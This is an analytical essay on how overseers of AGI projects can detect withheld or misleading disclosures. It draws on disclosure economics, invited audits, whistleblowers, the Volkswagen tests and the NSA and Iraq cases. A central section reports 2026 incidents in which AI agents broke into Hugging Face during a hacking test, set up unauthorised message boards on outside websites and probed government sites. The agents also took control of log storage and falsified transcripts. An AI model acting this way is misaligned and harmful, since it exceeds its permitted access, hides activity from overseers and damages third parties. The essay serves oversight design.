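*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls the overseer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom's example is a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, and he applies the same reasoning to vague statements. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it barely exceeds it. Likewise, an overseer who reads that a model scored "below 25%" should assume it scored 24%.

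Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. If an official has time to read only five of 40 test results, and the project chooses which five, the official should likewise assume that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five.

#### When the project may not know

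The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the project has the information. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect any withholding, which an AGI project's overseers can rarely do.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why company managers withhold information they could release without harming the business. In the model, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't tell them from managers who know nothing.

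Now add six projects that haven't run the hacking test and whose models would score 50% on average. These six have no score to report, so they must stay silent. If the four projects with 100% and the four with 80% stay silent too, the average for all 14 is (6 × 50 + 4 × 80 + 4 × 100) ÷ 14, or about 73%. A project that scored 80% now looks better by saying nothing, so the unravelling stops there. The projects with 60% still report.

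Silence is still a warning, since the 14 silent projects average 73%, compared with 50% for all 30. But an overseer who assumes 73% underestimates the eight projects that are hiding something, and one who assumes 100% is unfair to most of the six that aren't.

The overseer can avoid this problem by establishing whether a result exists before asking what it is. The advance register and the automatic log of test runs would identify the 24 projects that had run the test, and the overseer could again infer a bad result from their silence. Without such records, the overseer can ask for a signed answer to "Has anyone run this test on this model?" A project that has run the test would then have to lie to pass for one of the six that haven't.

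#### When the reader is too trusting

The argument also assumes that readers work out what silence means. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a simpler experiment. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The two had the same conflict of interest as in the complexity game.

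In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean a 1. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80%, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11%.

Senders gained by withholding a 2 because receivers guessed too high after silence. When receivers got no feedback between rounds, their average guess after silence was 2.24 if players kept the same role and 2.28 if they switched roles. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. They underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they thought a silent sender could easily have a middling number.

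Receivers did no better when the payments were ten times larger. Experience as a sender did not solve the problem either, since participants who played both roles withheld bad numbers shrewdly but trusted other people's silence. An overseer that hires former project staff should not assume they will be sceptical readers.

Telling receivers the true number after every round did help. Their average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback, but they can record what officials assumed about each unanswered question and compare those assumptions with the truth whenever it emerges.

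Students playing for an average of about $27 are a limited guide to how a regulator's staff would behave. The game was also easier than a regulator's job in one respect, because receivers knew for certain that the sender had the number and had chosen not to report it. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2012 study which found that films distributors kept from critics before release tended to be worse, and that audiences did not fully allow for this.

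### Treating no answer as the worst plausible answer

An overseer can correct for its staff's trust in the project with a standing rule. Once a question's deadline has passed, and until the project fully answers it, the overseer sets its safeguards as if the worst plausible answer were true. An answer is plausible if an independent expert could defend it on the evidence. If the last model solved 65% of the hacking tasks, the worst plausible score for its successor might be 85%.

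Under this rule, the overseer doesn't have to prove that the project meant to evade the question, and officials don't have to decide under pressure how suspicious to be. The rule also gives a project a reason to run a test it would rather avoid, because the overseer will otherwise presume the worst, and the actual result is unlikely to be worse than that and may be much better.

But the rule could punish a project that honestly doesn't know the answer. There may not yet be a reliable test for some questions, such as whether a model would behave the same way if it believed no one was watching. The overseer should accept "we don't know" if the project describes what it has tried and gives a date for its next attempt. Dye's problem then returns, because a project that does know can say the same thing. The overseer therefore still needs the logs to check the answer.

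Partner states may disagree about which answer is worst. One may fear that the model is dangerous, while another fears that it is too weak to justify its cost. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses uncertainty about an audience's preferences as a reason not to disclose. The overseer should therefore state next to each question which answer it will presume.

The presumption of the worst answer should apply only to precautions, such as restricting access to a model or delaying its wider use. It is not evidence that this answer is true.

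The hardest problem is that a project may have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Smith cites research which found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times. The researchers attributed this to a wish to protect commercial secrets. An AGI project might likewise refuse to describe how it guards its model weights.

Presuming the worst about silent projects can push a project into disclosing too much. Suppose a project's model scores 80% on a test of dangerous capabilities, and disclosing the score would also reveal a valuable method. The project considers revealing the method as bad as having the overseer overestimate the score by 15 points, so disclosure is as bad for it as being thought to score 95%. If the overseer assumes that silent projects score 90%, the project stays silent and the method remains secret. If the overseer assumes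 100%, the project discloses. The overseer's estimate is then ten points more accurate than under the 90% assumption, but the method has been revealed.

The project should therefore also be able to answer by letting the overseer's cleared staff read the details on site, or by letting the neutral arbiter read them and confirm a short answer, such as "the score is between 75% and 85%". The presumption would apply only if the project refused both. Each extra reader could still leak the secret, and a small partner state with no cleared staff would have to trust the arbiter's answer. The overseer should apply the rule only to perhaps 20 questions whose answers would change its decisions, and accept an ordinary refusal on the rest.

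## Using sources the project does not control

Some evidence about a project comes from sources it does not control. In 2026, outsiders repeatedly found activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not made public, so we can compare what the company had said at each point with what others knew.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had realised that its agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a much fuller account.

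In late August a group of researchers called Nightingale searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. They found that agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, into a message board. Seetharaman and Satter reported this for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Other investigators joined the search, and Satter and Seetharaman described the new findings five days later in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

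*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) details the activity Transluce found on government websites. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) and Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* report OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had said | What others found |
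|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | On 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test | Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 28 July | That it had found nothing else of the same "severity or scale", although its models had also used a few accounts on other services | – |
| 26 August | That an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, and that agents had found ways to collaborate without permission in "rare cases" during training | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
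| 4 September | That the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face | Nightingale counted more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, starting in May |
| 9 September | Again, that it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale | Six sets of investigators found agents' messages on more than 10 other sites |
| 24–26 September | That agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites, that one had used a login it should not have used to get Census data, and that it was reviewing Transluce's findings | Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare break-in. Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a US Education Department website |
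| 30 September | – | Transluce reported more than 200,000 requests to that website on one day in June, and failed attacks on Canada's national library and archives |

Each party could see only part of what happened. Nightingale and Transluce relied on traces that agents had left on public websites and web archives, so they could not have seen the message board inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI found the Australian break-in by searching its own logs.

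OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents read public web pages to answer questions. Transluce's evidence partly supports this. The data that agents were looking for from the Education Department matched a question in a public set of research tasks, so nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. But an overseer can't tell from "most" how many cases were not routine, or how serious those cases were.

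### Why OpenAI did not mention the wiki

OpenAI told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. It later said that it considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

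The explanation about Hugging Face may well be true, but it accounts only for one report's omission of the wiki. If a project writes its reports one incident at a time, a fact can fall outside the scope of every report, and the project can justify each omission separately. The model clause requires the project to tell the overseer the fact, whichever report it belongs in.

The statement about similar cases is weaker. On 26 August OpenAI had mentioned "rare cases" of unauthorised collaboration during training. If those included the wiki, the disclosure was too general for readers to learn that agents had made thousands of edits to a stranger's website, or that its operator had spent hours clearing them up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. To judge whether such cases were "rare", readers would also need to know the total they were measured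 against.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks. According to Nolan, Nightingale found that the activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI knew by early July, two months before the public did, but may not have told the company's leaders. OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, and that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know the board existed.

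Four people also told Reuters that some staff had wanted a wider investigation and had met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. That denial covers only the legal team, so, as with Bronston's Swiss accounts, overseers should next ask whether anyone else discouraged investigation.

### What "severity or scale" leaves out

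OpenAI wrote in its July statement that it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack, which had compromised a whole platform. When Reuters asked in September how many sites its agents had used, the company replied with almost the same sentence, which did not include a number.

An overseer can test the sentence by comparing the two best-documented episodes. The wiki figures come from Nightingale's published data, as TechSpot reported them.

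| | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack | 3,103 agent names |
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files | 14,666 edits |
| Duration | 8 to 13 July | 11 May to 2 July |
| Effect on outsiders | Agents broke into a company's systems and obtained limited private data | Agents filled a public website with their messages |

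The sentence is accurate about severity. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this, but even attempted hacking is much less serious than taking control of a company's servers.

Which incident was larger depends on the unit. The wiki had fewer messages, but its activity lasted over seven weeks instead of six days. It also had more than twice as many participants if each name belonged to a different agent, though one agent may have used several names, or several agents may have shared one. OpenAI did not say what it was counting. Sam Altman later called Hugging Face "still the most severe event we've seen", a narrower claim that is easier to defend because it is not about scale.

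The sentence also doesn't cover incidents just below the threshold. OpenAI's security team had known about the Australian Medicare break-in for at least four weeks when the company repeated the sentence on 9 September. The sentence can still be true, because that break-in may have been less severe than the one at Hugging Face.

The word "identified" also limits the claim, because OpenAI was still searching. An overseer should ask what share of the logs the company had searched by that date, and request a list of every case it had found so far, regardless of severity.

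### How reliable are the outside counts?

The investigators who searched the web for more sites got different totals. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found agents' messages on at least 10 sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12. The volunteer group Swarmchasers counted at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Nightingale counted 23.

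The totals vary partly because the investigators used different evidence. Many looked for text identical to messages on the German wiki, for similar usernames, or for the same obscure research questions. Some traced activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. None of this is conclusive, since anybody can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher". Axios reported that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company and that much of the volunteers' work had not been independently confirmed.

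Transluce handled this uncertainty well. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI but doesn't prove it. Transluce's only evidence linking OpenAI to the Canadian attacks was similar tactics and timing, so Cable and colleagues declined to attribute them to OpenAI with confidence. An overseer's list should likewise record how strong the evidence is for each entry. Otherwise the project can discredit the whole list by disproving the weakest entry.

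Nightingale also published its data, which let others test and extend the findings. Willison turned the data into a searchable database. Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and was finding new sites. But everyone was searching for the same kinds of traces, so they could all miss agents that used different names or wrote nothing in public. Sydney Von Arx, who leads Nightingale, warned that all the counts were incomplete.

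### The METR and Redwood investigation

A project can also invite outsiders to investigate. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spend six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August examining the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the visit in enough detail for an overseer to learn from them.

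OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300. OpenAI also shared the contents of the board, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions.

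The investigators then checked for missing transcripts as auditors recommend. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the message board also came from OpenAI, and agents had gained control over the system that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly but could not rule it out. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

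The researchers answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. These covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had suggested versions of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the last one. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. These topics were out of scope:

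- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets
- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

OpenAI explained the dates by saying that an agent had first gained administrator access to the message board's system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. But the list left out the activity on the German wiki, which became the next scandal when Reuters revealed it nine days after METR published its report. An investigation of a broader pattern might have found that activity. METR did warn in a footnote that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had generally tended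 to improvise message boards since at least May.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the researchers paraphrased others. This was a form of declared withholding, because they marked the paraphrases and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR responded by correcting mistakes and changing the structure, emphasis and tone. An overseer should ask to see the versions from before and after OpenAI's comments, since a change of emphasis can mislead without altering any fact.

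METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them because most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, although versions of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warned that the model made errors its researchers did not catch for some time.

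Critics thought the terms too restrictive. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they study because their access depends entirely on those companies. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

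The investigation is still good evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had first said that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. METR also found that agents had done extensive research into altering their own transcripts. But the investigation is very weak evidence about whether anything else happened. An overseer that relies on invited investigators should choose the questions and dates itself, let the investigators widen the scope when they find something, and send disputed redactions to the neutral arbiter.

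### What AISI's count adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a report in August 2026 on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests. AISI counted all its runs.

A full count supplies the denominator that METR's data lacked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nearly all the transcripts it gave METR came from agents that had used the main message board. If there were 30,000 agents, 4% of them used the board. Another 1,000 might have misbehaved without using it, and METR would probably not have seen them. With a record of every run, a reader can calculate how often agents misbehaved and compare that with the rate in the next test.

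AISI was reporting on itself, so its count is not independent either. It doesn't sell the models it tests, so it has less reason to play down their behaviour, but it has its own reputation to protect. An overseer should ask a project for the same kind of count and compare the total with the automatic log of test runs.

### Four levels of assurance

Investigations can differ greatly in depth, so an overseer needs to know what a clean result means. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of these researchers work for organisations that could do the audits, including METR and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

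| Level | Duration | Access | Concealment it can detect | Concealment it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | Ready |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, incident information, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, problems in areas not sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
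| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, detailed logs, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Small hidden training runs, secret systems, selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

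In the invented example of the hacking test, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests, but might not bring out the model's full ability in a few weeks and could get a result close to the project's weaker one of 31 tasks out of 120. An AAL-2 auditor would also sample the project's test logs, and would find the run with 78 solved tasks if the sample included that log. An AAL-3 auditor would have all the logs, but if the project had never made the second run, they would not contain its result and the auditor would have to run the test itself.

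Audit conclusions at the lower levels are also easy to quote misleadingly. One of the paper's examples for AAL-1 says that auditors found no evidence of a dangerous ability "within our three-week evaluation using API access", meaning that they used the model only as a customer would. A project could leave out the quoted words and tell a partner state that independent auditors had found no evidence of danger. The partner state should insist on getting the conclusion directly from the auditor, along with its assurance level and conditions.

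#### How ready the levels are

AAL-2 should be available by now if the January estimate was right, but that estimate depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. The METR investigation had some features of AAL-2, such as raw transcripts and staff interviews, but it lasted six days and did not cover the company's wider practices. In October 2026 an overseer can reasonably expect AAL-1, and should press for AAL-2 and check that the auditor has months to work and can choose its own samples.

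AAL-3 depends on continuous monitoring and reliable compute accounting, which is still difficult. Anyone who already claims to offer AAL-3 or AAL-4 needs to explain how they solved those problems. Brundage and colleagues estimated that both levels would become feasible only if significant investment began soon.

Their cost estimates look low for a large incident. They estimated about $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain. METR used credits worth about $400,000 in six days, and OpenAI's log review cost more than that each day. A small partner state would probably have to share the cost of an audit with others.

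#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the company for a long period instead of visiting after something goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in September 2026 to hosting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators in permanent posts might have helped in May. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board, but the news did not reach the right leaders. An evaluator who talked to that team regularly would have given the news a second route out of the company. Long postings also have a drawback, because evaluators come to like their colleagues and depend on them for information. Krueger's worry about access also applies if the company can end the arrangement whenever it wants.

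An overseer therefore learns little from a pledge alone. They need to know who picks and pays the evaluators, which systems and meetings the evaluators can see, whether they may contact a regulator without permission, and what happens if the company asks one to leave. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision, and the money must come from someone other than the company. Those are good minimum terms, along with a duty to tell every overseer within a day if an evaluator loses access.

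### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell an overseer who knew about a problem and when, which outside measurements can almost never show. Nightingale could show that agents had used the German wiki, but it was people familiar with the matter who said that officials had known for weeks. Employees can also describe things that leave no trace, such as a decision not to run a test.

The law protects few of them. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

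If an engineer who runs training systems told Reuters about the wiki, SB 53 would probably not protect them, because the engineer's job isn't safety, Reuters isn't an authority, and messages on an old wiki aren't a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that America's AI transparency laws would not have covered these events, so there may have been nothing illegal to report.

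European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. Someone who goes to the press is protected only under certain conditions, for example if an authority has failed to act on an earlier report. EU countries apply the directive through their national laws, so it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

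Contracts can also silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. An overseer should demand a copy of every confidentiality agreement the project uses, and the founding agreement should cancel any term that stops staff from speaking to an overseer.

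Whistleblowers can be wrong without lying. An employee in one team may not know that another team has already fixed or reported a problem, and someone with a grievance may leave out facts that favour the company. OpenAI denied part of what Reuters' sources said, and outsiders could not settle the disagreement. The overseer should use a tip to decide which records to demand, and draw its conclusions from the records. It should ask for a wide range of documents to protect the source.

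Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding people who reveal undeclared computing capacity. Rewards suit that kind of tip because an inspector can visit the building and count the chips. They would work less well for claims about what managers intended, which are much harder to check.

### Independent measurement and the Volkswagen tests

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of two Volkswagens and a BMW, all diesels, on ordinary American roads. The council expected to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit on most routes. The BMW generally stayed within the limit.

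Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory. Their software detected the test and switched the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. The official results were accurate measurements, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions in normal driving.

The researchers published their findings in May 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen offered regulators technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the test.

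An overseer can check whether an AI model available to the public performs like the copy that the project supplied for testing. Its staff can open customer accounts in names the project doesn't know, run the same tasks on both versions, and compare the scores. The two copies can differ, as they did when Meta entered a customised model in the Chatbot Arena rankings. Brundage and colleagues propose a related check at AAL-2, in which auditors use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

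The method has a serious limit for an AGI project, because outsiders can't buy access to an internal model the way they can buy a Volkswagen. Partner states should therefore negotiate the right to pick a random date and test whichever model staff were using that day, under conditions the overseer sets. They should base some tests on real staff requests, because a model might behave differently if it recognises a standard test.

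A difference between two measurements also doesn't show what caused it. Volkswagen used that uncertainty to delay for over a year, and an AI project would have plenty of innocent explanations, such as different settings, a newer version or random variation. The overseer can limit such delays by agreeing with the project in advance how large a difference requires an explanation and how long the project has to provide one.

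### Partner states comparing what each received

A project with several partner states has to give them consistent accounts. If it doesn't, the states can find an omission by talking to each other.

Suppose the project tells state A that its model solved 31 of 120 hacking tasks. It tells state B the same, and adds that an annex describes some assisted tests. State C, which has closer ties with the host country, learns that the model solved 78. If the three states compare the highest score each has received, A and B immediately discover that there was a second run, without needing the project's logs, a technical team or a whistleblower.

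States that can't share documents with each other can compare cryptographic hashes of them. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice two different files never produce the same code. If A and B hold the same code for the September report, they have the same report. If the codes differ, they can ask why. The method fails if the project marks each copy with the recipient's name to trace leaks. In that case, the project should also give an unmarked master file to the neutral arbiter, who can check that the copies differ only in their markings.

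Differences between the versions can be legitimate. State C may have staff cleared to read sensitive details, and A and B may have agreed to receive less. The project should note these omissions in A's and B's versions, so that the comparison turns up only what they already know is missing. An undeclared difference in a material fact, such as the highest score, is much harder to justify.

Comparing reports has two main weaknesses. First, the project could give all three states the figure of 31, and their reports would agree even if they all left out the same information. Second, State C may prefer to say nothing, because knowing more than its partners gives it an advantage. Governments often accept secret information on condition that they don't pass it on, and the host country could use that condition to stop its partners from comparing what they know. The founding agreement should forbid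 the project from giving one partner a material fact on condition that the others never learn it exists.

Something similar happened to two overseers in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. On 7 September, three days after Reuters revealed the activity on the German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about that activity.

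There is an innocent legal explanation. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two, while a company doesn't have to answer a letter from two members of Congress. But the Commission would not say when it received the report. If the report came before 4 September, European officials already knew about the wiki while the two members of Congress who had asked about such cases did not. If it came afterwards, OpenAI told the regulator only once the press had the story, and the Commission would need to check whether the report was late.

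## Deciding whether a gap is error or deceit, and responding

An overseer that has found a gap in a report and received no good explanation must decide whether the project made a mistake or hid something. It can err by trusting too much or too little. An American court trusted a spy agency's false reports for more than two years. In 2003 the American and British governments treated gaps in Iraq's reports as evidence of weapons that did not exist.

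### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to oversee American spying, let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, but not what they said. Because nearly all the records belonged to people under no suspicion, the court let analysts start a search only from a phone number that they had specific reasons to link to certain terrorist groups.

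The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. Every day its computers compared the list with incoming records and alerted analysts to any match. In August 2006 the agency reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers, which it said had passed the required checks. It repeated that description in every later report, but most of the numbers had never passed. On 15 January 2009 the agency had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%).

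Justice Department lawyers learned this at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009. They emailed the agency that day to check that they had understood, got confirmation on 14 January, and notified the court the next day. The agency then tried to repair the list, loaded the wrong set of numbers, and shut the whole process down on 24 January. The department gave this chronology in its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), where it admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate and asked the court not to hold anyone in contempt.

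The NSA said some staff had thought the court's condition covered only "archived data", meaning records already stored in the agency's main databases, not records still arriving. The description began as a draft by one of the agency's lawyers, who asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The agency also said no single person had understood the whole system.

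Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March that the first explanation "strains credulity". The NSA read the condition as covering only archived records, and it decided when to archive a record, so it could also decide when the condition applied. It had given "archived" a private meaning, as the Defense Department's rules did with "collected".

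Walton did not find that anyone had lied, and his remedy did not depend on such a finding. He wrote that the misdescription, whatever its cause, had kept the court from stopping daily violations for over two years. In separate violations over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records from 2,373 unapproved numbers without realising that they were using the restricted data. After the agency had retrained its staff and changed its software, two more analysts did the same with 280 numbers. The court had trusted the government to police the programme, and Walton concluded that the court "no longer has such confidence".

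The NSA could keep collecting records, but it now needed the court's approval for each search unless there was an imminent threat to life. It also had to review the whole system and justify the programme's value. It reported on the review in August, and the court lifted the restriction on 3 September 2009.

### Iraq's 12,000 pages

In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to declare all its banned weapons. Under the resolution, false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Much of the file repeated older declarations, and it did not settle the inspectors' main questions about what had happened to pre-1991 weapons and materials.

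Some of the gaps were large. One Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Inspectors had also estimated, partly from the growth media that had exposed Iraq's weapons programme in the 1990s, that the country once had enough material to make more than 25,000 litres of anthrax. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush cited the anthrax estimate and said that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for the material.

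Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Security Council against this inference on 14 February, the month before the invasion began. He said of the 1,000 tonnes that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility.

Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. Searchers found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, in secret and with poor records, so it could not prove what it had done. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have them. According to Duelfer's report, some scientists kept quiet because they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid of what he would do if he found out.

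Suspecting Iraq was reasonable, since it had deceived inspectors for years and its scientists were still hiding where they had dumped the anthrax in 2002. But an organisation can deceive its overseers about one thing without being guilty of what they most fear.

### How much a gap reveals

An overseer can judge how much a gap should raise its suspicion by asking how often honest projects have the same gap. Suppose 10% of projects like this one are concealing something important, and this project can't explain some of its computing hours. That happens in 90% of projects that conceal something, but also in 30% of honest ones, because records are messy.

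Out of 1,000 such projects, 100 are concealing something and 900 are honest. The gap appears in 90 of the concealing projects and 270 of the honest ones. Finding it therefore raises the probability of concealment from 10% to 25% (90 ÷ 360), but three out of four projects with the gap are honest.

The overseer then checks the data centre's electricity records for signs of training that the project reported as ordinary use. Suppose this check finds a problem with 60% of concealing projects and 5% of honest ones. If the two checks are independent, 54 concealing projects and 13.5 honest ones fail both, and the probability of concealment rises to 54 ÷ 67.5, or 80%.

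The checks may not be independent, because a clerk who mislabels one training run could cause both the missing hours and the odd electricity reading. In the worst case, every honest project that fails the electricity check also has missing hours for the same reason.

| Out of 1,000 projects | Concealing | Honest | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Missing hours | 90 | 270 | 25% |
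| Missing hours and a failed electricity check, if independent | 54 | 13.5 | 80% |
| The same, if the failures overlap completely | 60 | 45 | 57% |

The electricity check is just as accurate in the last row as in the row above, but it adds less because it partly detects the same mistake again. Before the Iraq war, several governments' intelligence agencies seemed to confirm one another, but some of their evidence came from the same source. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

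The starting figure matters as much as the checks. With the same two independent results, an overseer that began at 1% would reach 27%, and one that began at 50% would reach 97%. Two partner states could therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely. They should at least write down their starting figures before the results arrive, because they may be tempted to adjust them afterwards.

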